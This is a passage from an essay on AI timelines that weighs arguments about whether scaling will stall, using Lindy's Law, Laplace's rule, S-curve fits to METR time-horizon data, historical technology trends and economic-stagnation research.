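Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error is in step 2. Step 1 supposes a method that can learn human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to arbitrary data, which may look nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour and fail on arbitrary data, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof works if the method has to learn every pattern a computer could quickly generate. But then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

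Guerzhoy argues that the proof must be wrong somewhere by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. Machines have been doing this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Real data are learnable because they have structure. For example, neighbouring points in a photograph tend to belong to the same object, and engineers design image networks to exploit this. A record of human chess moves follows the rules of chess. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is still too hard to learn despite its structure.

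One could try to repair the argument by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to predict from examples, such as encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They would need pen and paper, and if the data included the written steps, learning could become much easier. The algorithms people know how to carry out probably also exist as computer code, which could be in the data too.

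Van Rooij and colleagues say their result fits what we see, because AI systems look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. That pattern is real, but imperfect systems that are still improving would also show it, so it can't make up for the missing step in their argument.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as published but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that machines can learn to be human-like. In his 2026 paper, he also argues from evolution that if no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time, our own existence would be an extraordinary piece of luck, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This counts against very broad claims of impossibility, but it doesn't directly answer van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't involve learning from records of human behaviour.

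### Scale or new ideas

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite the essay, but Sutton told Patel in 2025 that he considers language models a dead end. He argued that they mostly learn to imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Language models now get some of that kind of experience through reinforcement learning, at least for code and mathematics, but this training normally ends when the model is released.

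Sutton, Sutskever and Karpathy all helped develop the methods they now find insufficient, so they are hard to dismiss as outsiders. In a survey that AAAI (2025) published alongside its panel's report, 76% of 475 respondents also thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

This figure comes from a question about a method, not a date, though many people have since quoted it as if it showed that AGI is far off. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 with the help of one new idea would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2200. Some respondents in the Cybernews survey doubted the method and still gave an early date.

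Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* paraphrases it as asking about adding computing power and data. Someone who read it that way could answer no and still expect success from better training methods. Others may have understood "current AI approaches" to include every existing method, not only language models.

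About 67% of the respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, so staff of the leading AI companies, who see unreleased results, were probably a small minority. Because the report appeared in March 2025, the answers can't reflect later progress. The survey is good evidence that most researchers expected scaling alone to fall short, but not that they expected a long delay.

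### From a ceiling to a long stall

Suppose that the sceptics are right and today's methods do have a ceiling below the human level. A stall of decades then requires a further premise, that no successor will arrive soon. Scott Alexander attacks this premise in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. ("Paradigm" here means a basic approach, such as the language model.)

Alexander first asks how large the missing idea would have to be. He argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, and language models to 2017, along with the transformer, the type of network behind them. LeCun and Gary Marcus mostly object to the later step, language models.

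Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since 2017, so the typical wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. For one as important as deep learning, it is 16 years. A standard mathematical form of the rule is:

chance of a successor within x years = x ÷ (t + x)

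where t is the time since the last such advance. Setting the chance at 25% gives three years for the first kind of advance and just over five for the second, which matches his figures. He concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI around 2030.

The same formula also gives the chances over longer periods, counted from 2026.

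| Advance needed | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As important as the language model | 53% | 73% | 89% |
| As important as deep learning | 38% | 60% | 82% |

These figures support the sceptics more than Alexander's conclusion suggests. They imply a 27% to 40% chance that no such advance arrives by 2050, so a stall of more than two decades would not be very surprising if today's methods top out below human level. A stall lasting until 2100 would be much less likely, at 11% to 18%. The chance that AI stays below human level is somewhat higher for both dates, because the next paradigm might also top out too early.

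The rule is crude, and its result depends on which advances count. The advance before deep learning on Alexander's list is the multi-layer network of 1967. Someone applying the rule in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years, but deep learning arrived the next year.

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will increasingly help them. A new method would also take less time to have an effect. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power, and the next method could use what already exists. He expects that if language models stopped improving, the companies would spend a few months trying ideas they had set aside, and progress would then resume where it had left off.

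Sceptics answer that nobody can schedule a breakthrough, because more staff and chips don't guarantee that anyone will have the right idea. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Alexander, Marcus argued that it probably does. Alexander himself says that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving, so the ideas they have set aside are mostly untested at large scale. New methods also tend to start out worse than mature ones and replace them only after years of work, so progress can look smooth in hindsight even if the wait for the switch was long.

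Someone can reject the sceptics' timing and still expect a longer wait than Alexander does. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about a possible brain-like successor to language models, thought cheap computing power and greater investment alone justified at most about a 25% chance of such a successor within ten years. The commenter put the chance higher after accounting for progress in language models, partly because a successor could build on them.

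If breakthroughs are unpredictable, though, we can't predict a long period without them either. Several companies, including LeCun's, are already looking for alternatives to language models without waiting for scaling to fail. A sceptic who predicts a stall of decades has to explain why all of these searches will fail for that long, and can't do that by pointing to the weaknesses of today's models.

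## How long do technological trends usually last?

Technological trends often last for decades, and forecasters have rarely been good at predicting when they will end. If we judge only by its age, deep learning has an even chance of continuing to 2040 and about a one-in-six chance of continuing to 2100. Evidence about what causes a trend can change those odds a great deal.

### Why the bend is hard to date

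People who doubt that AI will keep improving quickly often point out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid. An epidemic, for example, grows exponentially while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then slows as it runs out of people to infect. They are right that AI must also reach some limit, but we can't predict from this argument when it will.

The difficulty comes from the mathematics of the two curves:

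exponential: y = L × e^(r(t − t₀))

sigmoid: y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here L is the sigmoid's ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the sigmoid reaches half its ceiling and its growth starts to slow. Long before that date, the two curves are almost identical. The table assumes that the quantity at first doubles every four months, roughly as METR's time horizons have since 2024.

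| Time before the inflection point | Sigmoid's level, as a share of its ceiling | How far the exponential is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 year | 11% | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 33% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 100% |

METR's measurements are too imprecise to reveal such small differences early on. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the error in a model's horizon has usually been a factor of about two in each direction, which is as large as the gap between the curves at the inflection point. Many models together give a clearer picture than one, but the results also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping the length of tasks at eight hours lowers the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, about as much as a real bend would lower them a year before the inflection point.

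The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate, because sigmoids with ceilings of 100 hours and 10,000 hours differ by only about 1% while horizons are still under an hour.

### The Wharton forecast

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) nevertheless tried to estimate when growth would start to slow. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also considered a sigmoid, but put the inflection point far in the future.

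The paper shows the forecast ceiling only in a chart, but it can be estimated from the date of the inflection point, when the curve is at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 137 minutes. Since the curve passes close to the measured values, the ceiling can't be much above 274 minutes, or about four and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached that level. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes before the paper came out, but the model is not among the 15. That estimate alone would not have refuted the forecast, because its 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16, more than three times the highest plausible ceiling. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, which raised some horizons, but by far too little to explain the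 difference.

The sigmoid had appeared to fit the available data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues tested both on the same data they had used to fit the sigmoid. They also measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, an error of 20 minutes on GPT-5 counts heavily, while a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, hardly counts. The score therefore depended mostly on a handful of recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons.

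Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning, so rapid gains in reasoning can hide a plateau in the base model. They date the inflection points to November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless someone finds another advance as important as reasoning.

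This forecast became testable just as the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The evidence since July counts against it. GPT-6 Astra continued the usual rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's November tests still showed exponential growth in some capabilities. But a few months is a short test, and the researchers called their work a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

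Their later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. It doesn't address the models that exceeded the first curve.

That call is reasonable, because the same data support very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's task results, and all four matched equally well. A steady exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, an accelerating curve reaches it in November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never does. The data gave some evidence against a slowdown, since a flexible curve that could have grown more slowly than an exponential grew faster. But the choice between a ceiling and no ceiling depended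 mainly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use models' release dates to calculate their horizons, so the exponential trend isn't a product of its method. They revise several individual horizons but don't dispute the exponential growth.

Another S-curve forecast also put the point of fastest growth at about the time it was written. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fitted an S-curve to the number of AI papers and placed the current wave of AI between 2009 and 2040. Since the curve is symmetrical, growth is fastest around 2024 or 2025. But the number of papers is a poor measure of capability. Researchers could publish fewer papers while models improved faster, for instance if companies kept more results secret.

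### What dozens of technologies show

If we can't determine the shape of the curve from the data on AI, we can at least look at how often similar trends in other technologies have continued. The best evidence comes from comparing old forecasts with later results.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. For each one they took only the data available at some past date, forecast the later costs and checked the result, a method called hindcasting. They used a general form of Moore's law, in which cost changes by a steady percentage each year. (The original law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.) They also allowed for random shocks:

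log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + shock

In this model shocks accumulate. If a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher level, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old trend line. The forecaster also has to estimate the average yearly change from limited data, and an error in that estimate grows with every year of the forecast. If the shocks are independent, the two sources of error add up to:

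expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The table gives the typical error for shocks of 10% and a trend estimated from five yearly changes.

| Years ahead | τ + τ²/m | Typical error in the forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 37% |
| 10 | 30 | a factor of 1.7 |
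| 20 | 100 | a factor of 2.7 |

Farmer and Lafond added that a shock in one year often carries over into the next, which makes forecast errors larger. Once they accounted for this, the errors for very different technologies followed the same pattern. Trends sometimes broke, but not so often or sharply that forecasting became useless. For solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, the method gave a 5% chance that they would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

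Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared several forecasting rules on a very similar set of technologies. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles, performed best, but Moore's law did almost as well. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5% a year. The error itself therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of years ahead, so a 20-year forecast is about four times as far off as a 10-year one. Farmer and Lafond criticise Nagy's study for treating shocks as temporary, which made its short-term forecasts less accurate.

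*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount, so the good performance of both laws doesn't provide two independent reasons for confidence. Their forecasts for AI would still differ if investment collapsed, because Moore's law depends only on time, while Wright's law predicts slower progress when people produce less.

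These studies support extrapolating AI progress for a few years, with growing uncertainty after that. METR's time-horizon data go back about seven years. If AI capability behaves like the costs in these studies, the formula implies that the typical error of a forecast for 2050 is about five times that of a forecast for 2029, measured on a logarithmic scale.

But capability may not follow the same pattern as cost. A cheaper solar panel still does the same job, while progress in AI requires systems that can do new ones. Long cost records also exist mainly for technologies that people kept making, so the sample probably contains too few that failed early. Even for computers, a steady percentage rate of improvement is only an approximation. Farmer and Lafond note that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may hold well only for spans of up to about 50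 years.

Some widely used technologies had no improving trend. Coal, for example, cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890, adjusted for inflation, despite being used the whole time.

### Trends that stopped

The cruising speed of airliners roughly tripled in 22 years, from about 300 km/h for the Douglas DC-3 in 1936 to about 900 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958. It has hardly changed since. If it had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would now fly at about 27,000 km/h, almost fast enough to orbit the Earth. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

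Aircraft speed records kept rising for longer because engineers changed methods. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander describes three or four successive generations of engines, each better than the one before and each improving until it reached its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976, and nobody has since had enough reason to pay for a faster one. AI progress could similarly continue after language models reach their limits, but only if someone develops and funds a successor.

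Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, rose from 5 million in Intel's 8086 of 1978 to 3.8 billion in its Pentium 4 of 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. Engineers kept the heat under control by lowering the voltage as they made transistors smaller. Around 2004 they could no longer lower the voltage enough, and Intel abandoned a planned chip with 4 billion steps per second. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 billion, an increase of less than 60% in more than 20 years.

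The rapid rise in clock speed ended within a year or two, so a forecaster who waited for a gradual slowdown would have had little warning. But total computing power kept growing because designers put several processors on one chip and later used graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once. Someone who predicted in 2004 that heat would make computing stagnate would therefore have been wrong, even though heat did limit clock speed. AI likewise kept improving when pre-training plateaued after GPT-4, because developers switched to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

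Nuclear power did not become cheaper over time, as its supporters had expected it would. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, and by Farmer and Lafond's figures, the cost of electricity from new American plants then doubled or tripled. Builders kept changing their designs, safety rules became stricter during construction, and high interest rates made delays expensive. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years. For decades, experts forecast costs about a third of the real ones. The physics of reactors had not changed, so a forecast based only on technical limits would have left out the reasons for the halt.

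### Bends that forecasters called too early

Solar power is the best-known case of the opposite mistake. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that the amount of solar power added each year would stop growing, but it kept growing at about the same rate. Alexander also cites the United Nations, which repeatedly forecast that the fall in countries' birth rates would slow immediately. His third case is the Wharton curve.

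Falling birth rates and growing solar power must both level off eventually, but the forecasters had no good reason to expect that in the year they made their forecasts. A high growth rate makes further growth look implausible, but growth may continue for another 20 years and look just as implausible throughout.

Alexander chose only examples of people who predicted a trend's end too early, so his examples can't show whether that mistake is more common than the opposite one. Experts made the opposite mistake about nuclear costs, expecting improvements that never came. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are stronger evidence than either kind of anecdote because they include all 53 technologies, whether the forecasts succeeded or failed.

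### The age-of-trend rule

The best way to forecast the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For example, an engineer could have worked out roughly how fast a jet airliner can fly economically. Similarly, estimates of chip production suggest that AI's computing power will grow more slowly from about 2029. If we knew nothing about the causes, we would have to base the forecast on the trend's age.

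Suppose that we observe a trend at a random point in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has already passed, so that every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The remaining life is then (1 − u)/u times the present age. This is at least k whenever u is no more than 1/(1 + k), so:

chance of lasting at least k times its present age again = 1/(1 + k)

Deep learning is 14 years old, if dated from its success at recognising objects in 2012. Under the rule Alexander calls Lindy's Law, the chance that its progress continues for another 14 years, to 2040, is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The chance that it continues until 2100, which is another 74 years or 5.3 times its present age, is 1/(1 + 5.3), or about 16%. Alexander used the same rule in his earlier argument about how long a successor to language models would take.

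Alexander explains the rule by comparing two geysers. One that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to. For AI, he counts from 2019, which is usually given as the start of rapid scaling. He therefore expects the trend to last about seven more years and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two.

The starting date changes the result considerably.

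| Trend and starting date | Chance of lasting to 2030 | To 2050 | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computers, 1945 | 95% | 77% | 52% |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 78% | 37% | 16% |
| Rapid scaling, 2019 | 64% | 23% | 9% |
| Faster progress with reasoning models, 2024 | 33% | 8% | 3% |

These figures make it likely that rapid AI progress will end before 2050, but that would not necessarily mean a stall. The trend could end because progress slows down, because it speeds up, or because AI has become as capable as people. It matters more whether the trend ends before AI reaches human level. Hobbs and colleagues calculated that an unbroken trend could bring human-level AI by 2037. The age rule gives deep learning a 56% chance of lasting that long, and rapid scaling a 39% chance.

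The rule assumes that now is a random moment in the trend's life, but there are good reasons to doubt this. People become interested in a trend when it is moving fast and attracting money, which may happen more often near its peak. That would make the rule too optimistic about continued progress. Starting dates are also chosen in hindsight, as the table illustrates.

If progress depends on computing power, it may also be better to measure the trend's age in doublings of compute than in years. If those doublings slow after 2029, the same number would take longer, so the trend could last more years but bring less progress in each.

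The most serious objection is that the rule ignores what we know about AI, including the supply of chips, the gains from new training methods and the weaknesses of today's models. The rule is useful mainly as a check on people who claim to know none of this and still expect progress to stop next year or to continue until 2100.

### Laplace's rule

The same kind of reasoning can estimate when human-level AI will arrive, using only the fact that it hasn't arrived yet. In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every possible success rate was equally likely at the start, then after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2).

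Researchers founded AI as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so they have had 70 years without success. If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of 74 more failures is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145

Nearly all the numbers cancel, so the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2100 is 74/145, or about 51%, and the chance by 2050 is 24/95, or about 25%. Neither calculation uses evidence about how much AI has improved.

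Laplace's rule and the age-of-trend rule both imply that whatever has lasted a long time is likely to continue. Here, Laplace's rule applies to the long absence of human-level AI, and the age-of-trend rule to the long improvement in AI. If continued improvement leads to human-level AI, either the absence or the improvement must end.

Laplace's rule clearly starts too high when applied to AI in 1956. It gives the field's founders a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, and even they did not expect to succeed that quickly. Because the estimate starts so high, 70 years of failure lower it a great deal, but it may still be too high.

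Tom Davidson developed a more careful version for Open Philanthropy in 2021. He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on comparable goals, such as ambitious technologies that a whole research field is trying to build, or famous mathematical conjectures. If p is the first-year chance, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure becomes:

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

A 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year gives such goals an even chance of success within 99 years. The table shows how much the answer depends on which goals seem comparable.

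| Time in which half of comparable goals succeed | First-year chance | Human-level AI by 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 2 | 25% | 51% |
| About a century | 1 in 100 | 12% | 30% |
| About three centuries | 1 in 300 | 6% | 17% |
| About a thousand years | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% |

These estimates make a mediocre century look much more likely than most current forecasts do, because they leave out everything researchers have achieved since 1956. Even so, they make extreme confidence hard to justify. Someone using this method can give human-level AI less than a 10% chance by 2100 only by comparing it with goals that typically take about 600 years. Few goals have taken people that long, as Michael Vassar pointed out in his reply to Aaronson.

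Davidson also considered counting research effort or computing power instead of years, since a year with thousands of researchers gives more chances of success than a year with a few dozen. If research effort has doubled every ten years since 1956 and continues to do so, the 24 years to 2050 will contain over four times as much research as the past 70 years. Laplace's rule, applied to amounts of research, then gives about an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2050. But the growth in research effort is another trend that could stop before then.

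## How common is long stagnation, and would a stall in AI bring one?

For most of history, living standards hardly changed from one century to the next. Fast growth has lasted only about 200 years, and in rich countries it has been slower since the 1970s. A stall in AI would make a technologically mediocre century more likely but would not be enough to cause one.

Small differences in yearly growth compound into large differences in output over a century. Output per person would grow to about 1.6 times its starting level at 0.5% a year, 2.7 times at 1%, and 7.2 times at 2%, a rate close to the American average since 1870. A mediocre century could therefore still leave people much richer than at its start.

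### Growth before 1800

Economic historians estimate that world output per person grew by less than 0.1% a year before 1800, or less than about 10% a century. People kept inventing things, but population growth absorbed most of the gains.

A few societies did much better for a while. The standard example is China under the Song dynasty, from 960 to 1279. The Chinese had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and magnetic compasses, and by one contested estimate they made as much iron in 1078 as most of Europe did around 1700. Progress then faded, and historians variously blame the Mongol conquest, later rulers who restricted foreign trade, and labour so cheap that machines saved little money. The Dutch Republic and Baghdad under the Abbasid caliphs had similar periods of progress that did not last.

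These cases show that growth can end, but they are a poor guide to how likely that is now. As a base rate they favour stagnation, since several periods of growth ended and only the one that began in 18th-century Britain has continued. But Song China was a single empire with a small educated class, so one invasion could do lasting damage. Researchers now work in dozens of countries and share results within days, and all of those countries would have to stop advancing for the whole world to stagnate.

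### The slowdown since the 1970s

The economist Robert Gordon made the best-known case for a modern slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. In the United States it grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, and only about a third as fast afterwards. Gordon argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870 brought gains that people can have only once, such as getting running water or electric light at home.

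DeBoer's essay *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* supports Gordon with figures about daily life. American households spent about half their budgets on food in 1870 and 15% in 1970. In 1900 about 100 of every 1,000 American infants died in their first year. By 1970 the number was about 20, and it is now just under 6. In deBoer's view, software has hardly changed how people heat homes, travel or build, and language models show no sign of changing these things either.

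The infant deaths are weaker evidence of stagnation than they look, because there are fewer lives left to save. Once only 20 infants in 1,000 die, no invention can save another 80. The death rate fell by a little over 2% a year both before and after 1970, so by this measure medical progress has not slowed.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had used up its easy sources of growth, but he predicted in the subtitle that it "Will (Eventually) Feel Better". There are some signs of a recovery. American output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over a century, the faster rate would multiply output per hour by 8.8 and the slower one by 4.4. But seven years is a short period, and a similar boom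 that began in the mid-1990s lasted about ten years.

### Why each advance takes more research

A simple equation helps explain the slowdown:

growth of technology = research productivity × research effort

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured both factors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research aimed at raising corn and soybean yields grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009 on their narrowest measure, but yields rose no faster. Across the American economy, research productivity had fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s, so research effort had to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

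A rough calculation shows what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Technology advanced by a little under 2% a year in that period while research productivity fell by 5%, so each 1% advance made the next one about 3% harder. If technology now grows at a yearly rate g₀ and research effort stays constant, then after t years:

technology = today's technology × (1 + 3 × g₀ × t)^(1/3)

With g₀ at 1%, technology improves by a factor of only 1.6 (the cube root of 4) in a century, and by the end it is growing by just 0.25% a year. Doubling research effort once and keeping it at that level for the whole century raises the factor only to 1.9. Research effort has to keep growing to avoid a slowdown.

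The calculation assumes that discoveries continue to get harder at the same rate. A new field can interrupt this trend, because its first discoveries are often easy. Deep learning researchers, for example, found many easy improvements soon after GPT-3 appeared. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy already include the new fields of the past, and research productivity still fell by an average of 5% a year.

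A separate claim, that new research has become less original, is less secure. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They looked at how later authors cite a paper. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the works it built on. The score is:

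disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and C is the number that cite only its references. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues found a serious problem in the data. If the database lists no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, so the paper gets the highest possible score, 1, as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries became rarer over time, and Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to this. Their criticism doesn't affect Bloom and colleagues' results, which don't depend on citations.

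Research effort could also stop growing because there are fewer people to do research. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones showed that if the population shrinks at a steady rate, the total amount of research people ever do is finite, and living standards level off as the population dwindles. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, for example, all future research would add up to only what today's number of researchers could do in 100 years.

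The effect on this century is much smaller. By 2100, the shrinking group would have done 52 years' worth of research at today's rate, compared with 74 years' worth for a group of constant size. The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, and countries such as India could train a larger share of their people as researchers. Falling population is therefore a stronger reason to expect technological mediocrity in the 22nd century than in this one.

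### MacAskill's estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considered four paths for this century and thought stagnation was the most likely, at 35%. He meant a slowdown in economic growth, and he counted global catastrophes separately.

His main reason is that discoveries are getting harder to make. Research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, but productivity growth has stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Albert Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working in a patent office, whereas the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, took thousands of people and about $5 billion. MacAskill also worries about a falling population and an increasingly uniform world culture. If that culture turned against innovation, there might be no country different enough to restart growth.

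He thinks that stagnation could last a very long time. Even if it had a 90% chance of lasting only a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its average length would be:

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

Almost all of this average comes from the unlikely case, so it has no bearing on what happens before 2100.

Five members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, considered the same question in 2022 and put the chance of stagnation at 5%, with individual answers from 1% to 10%. Most of the difference is about AI. MacAskill gave about a 33% chance to AI that transforms the economy this century, while Samotsvety's forecast was 81%. If such AI rules out stagnation, the estimates imply these chances for a century without it:

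MacAskill: 35% ÷ 67% ≈ 52%

Samotsvety: 5% ÷ 19% ≈ 26%

Combining MacAskill's view of other technology with Samotsvety's forecast for AI gives a 10% overall chance of stagnation (52% of 19%). The rest of the disagreement is about how much other technologies could do to prevent stagnation. Some of MacAskill's critics think that a country facing stagnation would turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement, which are now held back more by taboos than by technical difficulty.

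All of these numbers are personal judgements from before ChatGPT. They are still useful for thinking about an AI stall, because they suggest that without transformative AI the chance of stagnation is between a quarter and a half.

### Progress in biology and energy

People who doubt that technology has stagnated often point to biology. Nobody had sequenced a complete human genome before this century. Sequencing one cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Scientists have since developed gene editing, vaccines based on messenger RNA and effective drugs for obesity. In energy, solar panels have been getting cheaper for decades, and the price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by about 90% since 2010.

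Medical progress is easy to overlook because people don't notice when a vaccine keeps them from getting a disease, whereas a family's first car in 1920 changed its daily life within a week. New treatments also take years to test, so today's patients mostly benefit from old discoveries. Economic statistics miss much of the value of better health and free internet services. MacAskill replies that the statistics probably missed even more before 1970, including benefits from indoor plumbing and antibiotics.

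Research has become more expensive in biology too. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Cheap energy could do more to prevent a mediocre century, because almost every industry uses energy, but so far solar power and batteries have mostly replaced other ways of doing the same things.

### If AI stopped improving today

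Even if no better model ever appeared, people would keep finding uses for existing ones. Companies usually take decades to reorganise around a major invention, and most of the gain comes from the reorganisation.

Electricity in factories is the standard example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. The first owners to adopt electricity often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. Later, engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Machines no longer had to be crowded around the shafts, so factories could spread them out on one floor in the order of the work. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and didn't pass half until around 1920.

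Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains appeared in American statistics about eight years later. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes one explanation, the productivity J-curve proposed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A company that adopts a new technology first spends time on training and new procedures. Statisticians count the hours but not the know-how the company builds up, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Counting the hidden investments that accompany computers and software would put the level of productivity 15.9% above the official figure.

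Existing AI also has proven uses that most employers have yet to adopt. Imas summarises a Swedish trial in which doctors screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer, using AI for half of the women. In the AI group, doctors did 44% fewer image readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. Hospitals elsewhere could copy this without further progress in AI.

### How much could existing AI add?

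Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Nobel laureate, produced the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, which gives the effect on the whole economy as:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimated that AI could help with tasks worth 19.9% of the economy, and that using it would be profitable within ten years in 23% of these. Early experiments suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs, and labour made up about 57% of the cost of the tasks. The gain over a decade is then:

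0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

He lowered this to about 0.55%, or less than 0.06 percentage points a year, because the experiments covered mostly easy tasks, on which AI does best.

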